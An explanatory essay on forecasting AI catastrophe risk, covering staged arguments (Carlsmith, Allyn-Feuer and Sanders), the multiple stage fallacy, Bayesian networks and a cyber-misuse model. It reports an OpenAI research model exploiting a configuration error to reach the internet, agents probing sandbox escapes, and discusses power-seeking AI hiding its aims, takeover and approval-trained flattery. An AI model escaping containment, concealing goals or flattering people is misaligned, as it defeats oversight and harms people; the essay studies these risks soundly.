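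In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

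At the end of September, six companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In early December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Democrats had already won both houses of Congress for the coming session. Lawmakers had circulated several bills but had not agreed on what a law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

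After a visible danger, the company responsible acted with caution within weeks, and the industry reached a voluntary agreement within about ten weeks. After more than four months, Congress has not passed a binding law. This is evidence of a positive link between accidents and "strong regulation" if a forecaster counts voluntary agreements, but very little evidence so far if the forecaster requires a binding law. Congress usually takes longer than four months to pass one, however.

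It is also hard to know how much of the caution the accident caused. OpenAI's two reasons for its August pause both reflect the growing ability of AI systems to hack. That ability is a common cause, because it makes accidents more likely and gives companies reason for caution even without one. Public opinion may have contributed too. In a September poll cited by AP, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The timing of the bill and OpenAI's own statement make it reasonable to believe that the Hugging Face breach had some effect, but we can't tell how large it was because we can't observe the same months without the breach.

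News of a pause can raise a forecaster's estimate of risk even if the pause itself reduces risk, because a developer is more likely to pause after alarming results. As an invented example, suppose a developer's private tests have a 0.3 chance of being alarming. The developer pauses with probability 0.6 after alarming tests and 0.1 otherwise. Without a pause, the risk of a serious accident is 0.5 after alarming tests and 0.1 after reassuring ones. A pause cuts these risks by a fifth, to 0.4 and 0.08.

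The overall probability of a pause is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, and 0.18 of that comes from alarming tests, so a pause means a probability of 0.72 that the tests were alarming. An outsider's probability of a serious accident after hearing of a pause is then

0.72 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.08 = 0.31

The outsider's estimate was 0.20 before the news. The pause lowers the risk in every case, but hearing about it raises the estimate by half. If a law required a pause whatever the tests showed, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.08 ≈ 0.18, compared with 0.22 if nobody ever paused. The outsider should therefore treat a voluntary pause differently from a compulsory one.

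If danger does bring caution, the common cause in the five-factor example needs to change. Suppose that in the half of worlds where fast growth, hard alignment, concentrated power and loss of control each have a probability of 0.95, the danger is so visible that states cooperate more, and weak coordination has a probability of only 0.45. In the other half, where those four answers have 0.45, states see little reason to cooperate, and weak coordination has 0.95. All five marginals are still 0.7. The future in which all five likelier answers hold now has a probability of

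0.5 × 0.95^4 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45^4 × 0.95 = 0.203

which is about half the earlier 0.396. The same future with strong coordination has a probability of

0.5 × 0.95^4 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45^4 × 0.05 = 0.225

The most likely full outcome now includes strong coordination, even though weak coordination is more than twice as probable overall. People still lose control in that outcome, because under these numbers danger makes strong coordination more likely, but coordination doesn't reduce the danger. A forecaster who thinks cooperation between states would help people keep control has to add that second effect, with the opposite sign.

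## Arguments that multiply stages, and the objections to them

A staged argument accounts for dependence between stages by making each stage's probability conditional on the earlier stages having happened. If those probabilities are correct, their product is, by the chain rule, the probability that every stage happens. Critics therefore object mainly that people misjudge the probabilities in predictable ways and that the outcome may not need every stage, and they rarely dispute the multiplication itself.

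### Six premises for a catastrophe by 2070

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or military strategy, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would let them do. In 2021 he gave these probabilities:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
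|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
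| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two figures of 40% lower the total most. For the third premise, Carlsmith expects fully safe systems to be very hard to build, but he is unsure how often an unsafe one would still look attractive to deploy. A system could hide its aims, but only some systems would have reason to, and developers will be watching for it. For the fifth premise, he points out that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the disempowerment of humanity.

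In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, but his note gives no new figures for the premises. Raising both 40% figures to 56% would roughly double the total, and so would raising either one to 80%. Readers who know only the new total can't tell whether he now expects alignment to be harder, people to respond worse to a disaster, or both.

### Ten conditions for transformative AGI by 2043

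Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call AI "transformative" if it does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for at most $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier conditions | Product so far |
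|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI systems don't cause a delay themselves | 90% | 0.67% |
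| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Several of these figures come from smaller calculations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. They think such a war would have a 75% chance of delaying AGI past the deadline, so the chance of derailment by war is 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%. For depressions, they assume a 10% chance of one in twenty years and a 50% chance that it would delay AGI past the deadline.

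The lowest figure, 16%, depends on how much computing power AGI will need. They estimate that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. At 2023 prices, a machine that did the same would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run. They divide the possible requirements into ten bands, from 10^16 operations per second or less to 10^25 or more, and give each a probability of 10%. They then estimate how much cheaper computing will become. Their table implies the following chance of success for each band:

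| Operations per second needed for one human-equivalent AGI | Chance that it costs less than $25 an hour |
|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | 98% |
| about 10^17 | 48% |
| about 10^18 | 8% |
| about 10^19 | 2% |
| 10^20 or more | close to 0 |

The average over the ten bands is (98 + 48 + 8 + 2) / 10, or about 16%. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that AGI needs far less computing power than they think a brain uses. Ajeya Cotra estimated that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second, which they criticise as far too low. A reader who accepts her estimate and thinks AGI will need about as much computing power as a brain should use 98% instead of 16%, which raises the final probability from 0.4% to 2.4%.

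### Which of the ten figures have aged

By 2026 none of the ten conditions had been met beyond dispute, but some of the arguments for low probabilities had weakened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 60% for algorithms on slow progress in walking robots, self-driving cars, radiology and the simulation of a worm with 302 neurons, and on the unreliability of language models. METR has since measured growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which makes 60% look low, but 100% would be premature while these systems still lack reliability.

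The 40% estimate for learning rests on the argument that people need 20 to 30 years of practice for many skilled jobs, and that an AI learning in the same way could not finish by 2043. For example, a robot chef that has to taste each soufflé before improving the next can't bake a hundred any faster than a person can. This argument still has some force for physical work, but it is largely out of date for work done on a computer, because systems trained in far less time already do parts of many skilled jobs.

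Nobody yet knows how much computing power AGI will need, so the 16% can't be judged yet, although it would look much too low if systems like those of 2026 needed only modest improvements to become AGI. The figures for robots, chip factories and power plants are mostly about production in the late 2030s, which events in 2026 can't settle. Pressure for regulation grew as AI improved, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. But OpenAI's pauses were short and Congress has not yet passed a binding law, so there is little reason to raise or lower the 70%.

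Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that a total above 10% seems to require unreasonably high probabilities, but a reader can reach 10% by changing three of their ten figures. If the reader considers both software questions settled and treats the first two conditions as certain, the total rises from 0.4% to 1.7%. If the reader also expects AGI to need little computing power and uses 98% for running costs, it rises to 10%.

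### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses five stages to argue that the risk of catastrophe is low. The book, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Each stage is a way for humanity to escape, and a catastrophe requires all five to fail. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, sets out the stages in a reply to the review.

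| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it fails | Product of failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
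| The systems can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog considers even 2.6% an alarming risk. Suppose a reader accepts his first and last figures but is less optimistic about the three in between, and gives them failure probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The total becomes

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.15

The two of them disagree only moderately about any one stage, but the reader's total is almost six times as high. Changing one factor changes the total by the same proportion, so raising a failure probability from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the total by two thirds, while raising one from 0.8 to 1 increases it by only a quarter. Disagreements about the smallest probabilities therefore usually matter most.

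Harms disputes the second stage in particular. Bentham's Bulldog bases his 70% estimate on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Harms thinks there is less than a 70% chance that developers will make meaningful use of this technique to build superintelligence. He also argues that rewarding approval teaches systems to tell people what they want to hear. He later accepted that Bentham's Bulldog may have meant current alignment methods in general, in which case much of this criticism does not apply.

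### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the typical misuse of staged arguments the "multiple stage fallacy". Harms quotes his account of it, which has three parts:

- People don't update far enough on the supposition that the earlier stages have happened.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary.
- They avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, so anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages.

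Harms argues that Bentham's Bulldog makes all three mistakes. The evidence differs for each mistake, and so does the mistake's importance in the other two arguments.

### Updating on the earlier stages

Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of making AI safe, and gives better methods the same 70% if ordinary training fails. But that failure would be evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each approach has a 90% chance of working if it is easy and 50% if it is hard. Each approach then starts with a 70% chance of working. If the first fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, and the chance that the second works falls to 57%. Using 57% instead of 70% for the third stage would raise his total from 2.6% to 3.7%.

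He replies, in a passage that Harms quotes, that he did explicitly suppose that the other stages had failed. If so, he must have given better methods more than a 70% chance before he supposed that ordinary training had failed. A forecaster can check whether they have updated on such a supposition by writing down two probabilities for each stage, one with the supposition and one without. If the two are always the same, the forecaster probably has not updated.

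Harms finds clearer evidence of the mistake where Bentham's Bulldog recommends taking "the outside view" on each step, which means starting from how similar questions usually turn out and ignoring the details of the case. But the probability of a late stage depends on those details. The forecaster has to imagine a world in which people have built superintelligent agents and every known alignment method has failed, and general doubt about predictions is little help in predicting what happens next.

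The fourth stage shows how hard this can be. A near miss would make the danger obvious, which should help people agree to shut the systems down. But people who have reached this stage have already failed twice to solve alignment, and a developer that has only fixed problems after they appeared is less likely to prevent the next one. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach shows that a warning can lead to a short pause instead of a shutdown, although the breach was much less frightening than an attempted takeover.

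Carlsmith says he adjusted his estimate for the fourth premise to account for the earlier ones, because he thinks costly failures become much more likely once strong incentives exist and safe systems are much harder to build. It is harder to decide how to adjust the fifth. He doubts the fourth partly because smaller accidents would prompt people to act, so a world that reaches the fifth has already failed to respond well enough. But $1 trillion of damage would be a far stronger warning than anything before it. A reader who gives more weight to the earlier failure than to the stronger warning might raise the fifth figure from 40% to 60%, which would raise the total to 7.7%.

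Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also adjust their figures, both up and down. They assume faster construction of chip factories, but also a higher risk of war in a world close to AGI, because countries that are falling behind may feel threatened. They may still have updated their figure for chips and electricity too little. They consider seven possible requirements, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers to more than a billion, and treat them as equally likely. The chance of meeting the requirement falls from 98% for the smallest to less than 1% for the largest, and the average is 46%.

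By this stage, however, AGI is supposed to cost less than $25 an hour, and on their own numbers most of the ways to achieve that involve AGI that needs little computing power. That should make the smaller requirements more likely, although training might still take a great many chips. If the four smallest requirements were equally likely and the other three impossible, the figure would be

(98 + 98 + 86 + 34) / 4 = 79%

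Their total would then be 0.7%. The correction is large for one stage but leaves their headline claim of less than 1% intact.

### Routes that the stages leave out

A staged argument gives the full probability of an outcome only if the outcome can't happen without every stage. Otherwise there is a second term:

P(outcome) = P(outcome and every stage happens) + P(outcome and at least one stage doesn't happen)

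The product of the stages is a lower bound, because the outcome could also happen without every stage holding. Carlsmith describes his own 5% figure as a lower bound. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or release one by accident even though it didn't look attractive to deploy. He says he would probably add one or two percentage points to cover such cases.

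The premises help to check whether that is enough. If advanced systems are not feasible by 2070, this kind of catastrophe is very unlikely by then, and almost any version of it involves systems that seek power and succeed. The omitted routes therefore lie mainly in futures where such systems are feasible but the second or third premise fails. The probability of those futures is 0.65 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.44. Adding two points to the total implies about a 4.5% chance of catastrophe within them. A reader who puts that chance at 10% would need to add 4.4 points, which nearly doubles the estimate.

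Omitted routes matter even more for the figure of 2.6%. It covers only catastrophes from misaligned AI, and Bentham's Bulldog separately puts the chance that people use AI to cause a catastrophe at about 8%. If the two don't overlap, his total probability of an AI catastrophe of either kind is about 10.6%. Harms adds that most systems could be aligned while a single rogue one seized power, perhaps by threatening people with a weapon that could kill all life. People might also lose control gradually as they hand over more and more to AI to keep up with competitors. To count these cases as failures of alignment or of shutdown, a forecaster would have to define those stages much more broadly than their descriptions suggest.

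A different problem arises with the first stage of that argument, which gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only what happens if someone does, so that 10% is no evidence against them. Leaving the stage out raises the total only slightly, to 2.9%. But the 10% includes the possibility of a global ban, and Harms objects to using the chance that people will act to prevent the risk as a reason to treat it as low. If people relaxed because they thought the risk was low, a ban would become less likely.

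The forecast for 2043 leaves out fewer routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss this objection and say they chose conditions that don't depend on a particular design for AGI. The condition about robots is the most open to dispute. They include it because much of the world's work is physical, and they invite readers who disagree to set its probability to 100%. Doing so raises the total only to 0.67%, and it changes the event to one in which AI transforms the economy without doing most physical work.

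### Reluctance to give extreme probabilities

The third part of the objection is that small errors on near-certain stages compound. Suppose a stage has a probability of 0.98, but the forecaster's judgement drifts slightly towards one half, and she says 0.932. (These figures come from the sampling model of judgement for a two-answer question.) With one stage, the error is less than five points. With ten such stages, the true product is 0.98^10 = 0.82, but hers is 0.932^10 = 0.49.

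This error does not seem to explain most of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's low estimate for AGI by 2043, though their method might appear to invite it. They use ten conditions, give none more than 95%, and avoid extreme confidence without a strong reason. They also admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result. But if the last five conditions, all at 70% or more, were certain, the total would still be only 1.1%. Most of the improbability comes from the first five, and four of those estimates would have to be badly wrong, not just a little too cautious, for AGI by 2043 to be likely.

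It is harder to say what counts as reluctance in the other two arguments. Figures such as 40% and 65% might reflect real uncertainty or just an inability to decide. Soares, reviewing Carlsmith's argument, was far more confident. Combining 65% for the first premise with 95% for the second and third together and 95% for the last three together gives 59%. The gap between that and Carlsmith's estimate is much too large to come from rounding near-certain stages down. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how AI development works, and counting stages won't settle which of them is right.

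Bentham's Bulldog notes that if things go wrong with 90% probability at each of five stages, they go wrong at all five only 59% of the time, and that the figure falls to about a third if each probability is 80%. The arithmetic is correct, but someone who is nearly certain of doom would have no reason to accept 90% for each stage. The illustration shows only that a person can't consistently combine that near-certainty with 90% at every stage.

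### What can be said for multiplying stages

By the chain rule, correctly splitting a question into necessary stages doesn't change its answer. If a forecaster's total falls each time she adds a stage, at least one of her conditional probabilities is wrong. The three parts of the objection are most useful as a checklist for finding the error. Using many stages doesn't by itself mean that a total is too low.

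Carlsmith also points out that a single overall estimate can hide how many assumptions are behind it. A person who says "30%" may never have asked whether anyone will have an incentive to build dangerous systems, or whether a disaster would prompt a response. The experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed that people often overrate the probability of a story with several causally linked steps. Splitting the story makes them consider each step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that their own result surprised them and changed their minds. This shows that the method can change people's first impressions, but not that it makes their estimates more accurate.

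One way to look for errors is to estimate the same outcome with a different number of stages. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, where he reduced his six premises to three. He gave 65% to the feasibility of advanced systems, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to a takeover that amounts to an existential catastrophe:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.6%

Strictly, this total should be no lower than the 5.1% from six premises, because the shorter argument also covers futures without strong incentives. The difference is small enough that it could be due to rounding. He also reversed the wording to estimate the chance that each premise would be false, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

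The agreement is weak evidence because the same person made all the estimates and was trying to keep them consistent. Carlsmith says he had grown used to thinking with six premises. A better test would give each version to a different group of people who had not seen the others. If the group with six premises gave a much lower overall probability than the group with three, the number of stages would be affecting their answers.

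### The same error in arguments for doom

The habits that make a catastrophe look too unlikely can also make it look too likely, if the argument treats survival as the outcome that needs many successes. Harms gives an example. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive the first year, then the second, and so on. Someone who knows nothing in particular about any of those years might give each one a 99% chance of survival, which sounds cautious. The chance of surviving all hundred is then

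0.99^100 = 0.37

so the chance of extinction is 63%, although no single year seemed dangerous.

The mistake is to keep using 99% for the later years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2% risk of extinction every year. The chance of surviving the first year is 99%, as before. But each year of survival is evidence that it is harmless. After 67 years, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen from one half to about 0.2, and the chance of surviving the next year has risen to 99.6%. The chance of surviving the whole century is

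0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98^100 = 0.57

A constant 99% would be correct only if surviving one year told us nothing about the next.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities also makes catastrophe look too likely when people must get through several dangers to avoid it. If there are ten dangers and people have a 0.98 chance of getting through each, the true risk that at least one defeats them is 18%. A forecaster who says 0.932 for each gets 51%, almost three times the true risk. The same small error would make a catastrophe that requires ten stages look too unlikely.

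Some arguments for doom take this form, starting from the claim that alignment methods must work at the first critical attempt, when AI systems become powerful enough that people can no longer correct them. Suppose 24 things change at that point, and developers have to be ready for each one. If they have an independent 95% chance of being ready for each change, their chance of being ready for all of them is only 0.95^24, or about 29%. For an overall chance of 90%, they would need about 99.6% for each change, which sounds like an absurd level of confidence.

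But the same argument would have implied that AI could never produce pictures people enjoy. An image generator has to draw hands, draw birds, choose pleasing colours and arrange a scene, and a sceptic could have listed two dozen such requirements and given each a modest chance. Image generators succeeded because a system that learned well from examples improved at all of these together. If alignment is similar, a method that prepares a system for one of the changes will usually prepare it for many of the others, and multiplying 24 separate probabilities greatly understates the chance of success.

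A defender of the argument can reply that nobody got image generation right at the first attempt. Early systems drew badly, developers corrected them over several years, and a bad picture harmed no one. People might not survive a comparable failure by a superintelligent system. This difference might make success harder, but it doesn't make the 24 problems independent. To justify multiplying the probabilities of solving each one, the defender would need evidence that learning some had been solved would barely change the probability that the others had been.

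## Models that represent dependence explicitly

A staged argument gives the probability that every step on one path into the future happens. A forecaster who also wants to know about other paths needs a larger model that includes every possible answer for each factor and records which answers change the probabilities of others.

### Probability trees

A probability tree begins with one question and has a branch for each answer. Each branch leads to the next question, until every path has an answer to every question. The forecaster gives each branch a probability conditional on the answers before it. By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that full outcome. Adding up the probabilities of all paths that share a feature gives the probability of a broader outcome.

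A tree can represent any pattern of dependence, because the same question can have different probabilities on different branches. But it requires many judgements. A tree for the five-factor example needs one probability for its first question, two for its second, then four, eight and sixteen, or 31 in total. If human control comes last, one of those sixteen is the probability of losing control given slow growth, hard alignment, dispersed power and strong coordination. Few people have views about AI detailed enough to answer sixteen questions like that.

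### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network needs fewer numbers because the forecaster first decides which factors depend directly on which. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network as nodes for the variables and arrows for the influences between them. The arrows cannot form a loop. If an arrow runs from growth to alignment, growth is a "parent" of alignment. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

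The five-factor example could have this network, with invented numbers:

| Factor | Parents | Conditional table |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | none | fast: 0.7 |
| International coordination | none | weak: 0.7 |
| Alignment | growth | hard: 0.8 if growth is fast, 0.5 if slow |
| Power | growth | concentrated: 0.8 if growth is fast, 0.5 if slow |
| Human control | alignment, coordination | lost: 0.9 if hard and weak, 0.7 if hard and strong, 0.4 if easy and weak, 0.2 if easy and strong |

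These tables contain ten numbers instead of 31. To find the probability of a full outcome, the forecaster takes the matching number from each table and multiplies them. The outcome with the more likely answer to each of the five questions has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

To find the probability of one answer, she works along the arrows from parents to children. The probability of hard alignment is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Control has two parents, so she weights each of its four numbers by the probability of that combination:

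0.71 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.29 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.29 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.695

If she learns that growth is slow, she replaces 0.71 with 0.5 and recalculates, and the probability of losing control falls to 0.59. Learning that growth is fast would raise it to 0.74.

Learning about an effect also changes the probabilities of its causes, against the direction of the arrows. Suppose the forecaster learns that people have lost control. Cases where alignment is hard make up 0.596 of the 0.695 total probability of losing control, so the probability that alignment is hard rises from 0.71 to 0.86. If she then learns that coordination was strong, it rises to 0.90, because weak coordination can no longer explain the loss. If she hadn't known whether people had lost control, learning about coordination would not have changed her probability that alignment is hard. Two independent factors can therefore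 become dependent once their shared effect is known.

Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. This network has no arrow from growth to control, which implies that growth affects control only by making alignment harder. A forecaster who thinks fast growth also gives people less time to react has to add that arrow, and the table for control then needs eight numbers instead of four.

### How many numbers a model needs

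The savings are larger when the model has more factors. With ten two-answer factors, a forecaster who assumes independence needs ten numbers. If she assumes nothing, she needs 1,023, one for each of the 1,024 full outcomes except the last. If each factor has at most two parents, no table has more than four entries, so 40 numbers are always enough. (The true maximum is 35. Since the arrows form no loop, at least one factor has no parents and another has at most one.)

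| Assumption about ten two-answer factors | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| All factors independent | 10 |
| At most two parents each | at most 40 |
| At most three parents each | at most 80 |
| No assumption | 1,023 |

Each extra parent doubles a factor's table, and extra answers increase the count even faster. If the ten factors had three answers each, the full joint distribution would take 59,048 numbers and the network with two parents each would take up to 180. So a forecaster who adds "something else" to every factor, to cover answers she has missed, has to estimate many more conditional probabilities.

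### Copulas and Monte Carlo sampling

A forecaster who believes that factors tend to go the same way, but can't say which influences which, can use a copula. This is a mathematical rule that joins marginal probabilities into a joint distribution without changing them. In the most common version, each factor gets a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and the factor's more likely answer holds if the score falls below a cut-off. The forecaster sets each cut-off to match the marginal probability, then chooses how strongly the scores correlate. With ten factors, the forecaster must choose ten marginal probabilities and 45 correlations, one for each pair.

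If the five likelier answers in the original example each have a probability of 0.7 and every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, all five hold with probability 0.37 and none holds with probability 0.055. The correlation between any two answers is then about 0.32. The earlier common-cause model had the same marginals and almost the same correlation, 0.30, but the probability that none held was only 0.025. Someone who knows the marginals and the correlations therefore still has to choose a copula, and the choice can double the probability of an extreme outcome.

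A network with five factors is small enough to calculate exactly, but 40 factors with two possible answers each have about a trillion combinations. Monte Carlo sampling estimates probabilities without listing every combination. In each run, a computer first picks an answer at random for each factor that has no parents, according to that factor's probabilities. It then uses those answers to find the right row of each child's table, picks the child's answer from that row, and continues until every factor has an answer. After 10,000 runs, the share in which people lose control is an estimate of the probability that they will. For a probability near 0.7, the typical error is about half a percentage point, and four times as many runs would halve it.

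Forecasters also use the method when they are unsure of the probabilities themselves. They give each input a range, draw a value from each range, calculate the result and repeat. In both cases, more runs reduce only sampling error, so a wrong conditional table still gives a wrong answer after a million runs.

### The Analytica model of 2023

In 2023 researchers turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model using Analytica, a program for building diagrams of linked quantities. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that an elaborate diagram can still leave out much of the dependence.

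Users entered six probabilities or chose those of Carlsmith's reviewers. They also entered estimates based on broader comparisons, such as the record of past predictions of catastrophe, and gave each source a weight. The diagram contained about 150 linked objects, but the main calculation still just multiplied the six probabilities. The model then used the weights to combine this product with the broader estimates into a probability of existential catastrophe. Among the reviewers, the median probability from the six premises alone was about 9%.

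Each premise was conditional on the earlier ones, so the chain handled dependence between the events. The model could also treat the six probabilities as uncertain. To do this, it fitted a curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise and sampled from the six curves separately, so one sample could combine a very worried reviewer's answer on alignment with a very relaxed reviewer's answer on takeover. The builders acknowledged that the six probabilities were probably correlated and that their model could not represent this.

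### The AI Safety Camp tree of 2026

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for research projects on AI safety, published a simpler model in 2026. Their website lets users choose a danger, such as human extinction, and a period, such as the next 30 years, and then put their own probabilities on a tree. According to Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, the team wanted a structure that people with very different views could all accept, so they required every part of it to be a mathematical statement. The tree has four branching points:

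- Does AI make the danger more likely or not?
- If it does, does most of the danger come from a single AI system or from several?
- If it comes from a single system, does that system have an internal model of the danger it is causing? (A simple missile detector with the power to order a nuclear strike would not.)
- If it has such a model, does it expect the danger to happen, or is it making a mistake?

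These questions lead to five kinds of world. The user enters the probability of the catastrophe in each, and the website multiplies each figure by the probability of that world and adds the results. As an illustration, a user might give 0.8 to AI worsening the danger, 0.4 to a single system being the main source if so, 0.9 to that system having an internal model, and 0.7 to it expecting the danger if it has one.

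| Kind of world | Probability of this world | Probability of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't worsen the danger | 0.200 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Several AI systems | 0.480 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| One system, no internal model | 0.032 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| One system that expects the danger | 0.202 | 0.50 | 0.101 |
| One system that makes a mistake | 0.086 | 0.20 | 0.017 |

The total is 0.17. The website then calculates the total's sensitivity to each input, meaning its derivative with respect to that input. For the probability of catastrophe in a given kind of world, the derivative equals the probability of that world. Raising the probability of catastrophe with several AI systems from 0.10 to 0.15 therefore adds 0.05 × 0.48, or 2.4 percentage points, to the total. The same increase for a single system that expects the danger adds only one percentage point, although that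 world contributes more than twice as much to the total. The user would therefore gain more from thinking further about futures with several systems.

The website compares two people's worldviews in a similar way. For each input, it calculates how far one person's total would move towards the other's if the first person adopted the second's number. In an example from Herrington, persuading the first person to raise the figure for several systems from 10% to 15% moves their total by 2.2 points, while persuading the second to make the opposite change moves theirs by 2.4. The effects differ because the two people disagree about how likely such worlds are. Agreeing on one input can widen the gap between the totals if it was the only input on which the person with the more pessimistic total was the more optimistic of the two. The site includes preset worldviews for well-known people, but AI generated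 them from public statements and those people have not endorsed them.

Building the tree changed the team's views. They had assumed that a dangerous AI system must want to be dangerous. Having to fill the last branch made them think about powerful, otherwise aligned systems that make mistakes, a possibility they now consider significantly more likely than before.

### A network for the misuse of AI

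The most detailed of the three models covers much nearer-term events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method for estimating the harm from AI. The steps are to choose scenarios, divide each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, select indicators of AI capabilities, ask experts how those capabilities change each part, and combine the answers in a Bayesian network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

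Each scenario has four components: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes. To use invented numbers, if 10 attackers each made 20 attempts a year, each attempt had a 3% chance of success, and each success caused $2 million in damage, the expected damage would be 10 × 20 × 0.03 × $2 million = $12 million a year.

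The network calculates an attack's chance of success from the probabilities of its steps. If the attacker needs both of two steps, it multiplies their probabilities. If either step is enough and the attacker can try both, it calculates the chance that at least one works. For example, two independent ways into a computer system with chances of 0.3 and 0.5 give a combined chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If trying one step rules out the other, the chance of success is just that of the step the attacker chooses.

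The parentless node at the top of the network is the AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Experts estimated, for example, how likely attackers would be to complete a step if they had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The score is a common cause of success at many steps, so a more capable system raises all those probabilities together. Each step otherwise depends only on success in the step before, and Murray and colleagues call the network "somewhat underparameterized". It can be used to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not, for example, how success at one arbitrary step changes the chance of success at another.

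In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with 2025 AI systems than without AI. Most of the underlying estimates came from a language model role-playing various experts, and one human specialist checked its figures. The report advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Even so, the method can estimate the expected damage per year, which no model of long-run outcomes can do. Cyberattacks happen many times a year, so past records can be used to estimate how often they succeeded before attackers had useful AI. The forecast covers only 12 months, during which the structure of the network may stay roughly right. It can also be checked against reported losses. If the model predicts ten times the usual damage and those losses don't change, something in the model is probably wrong.

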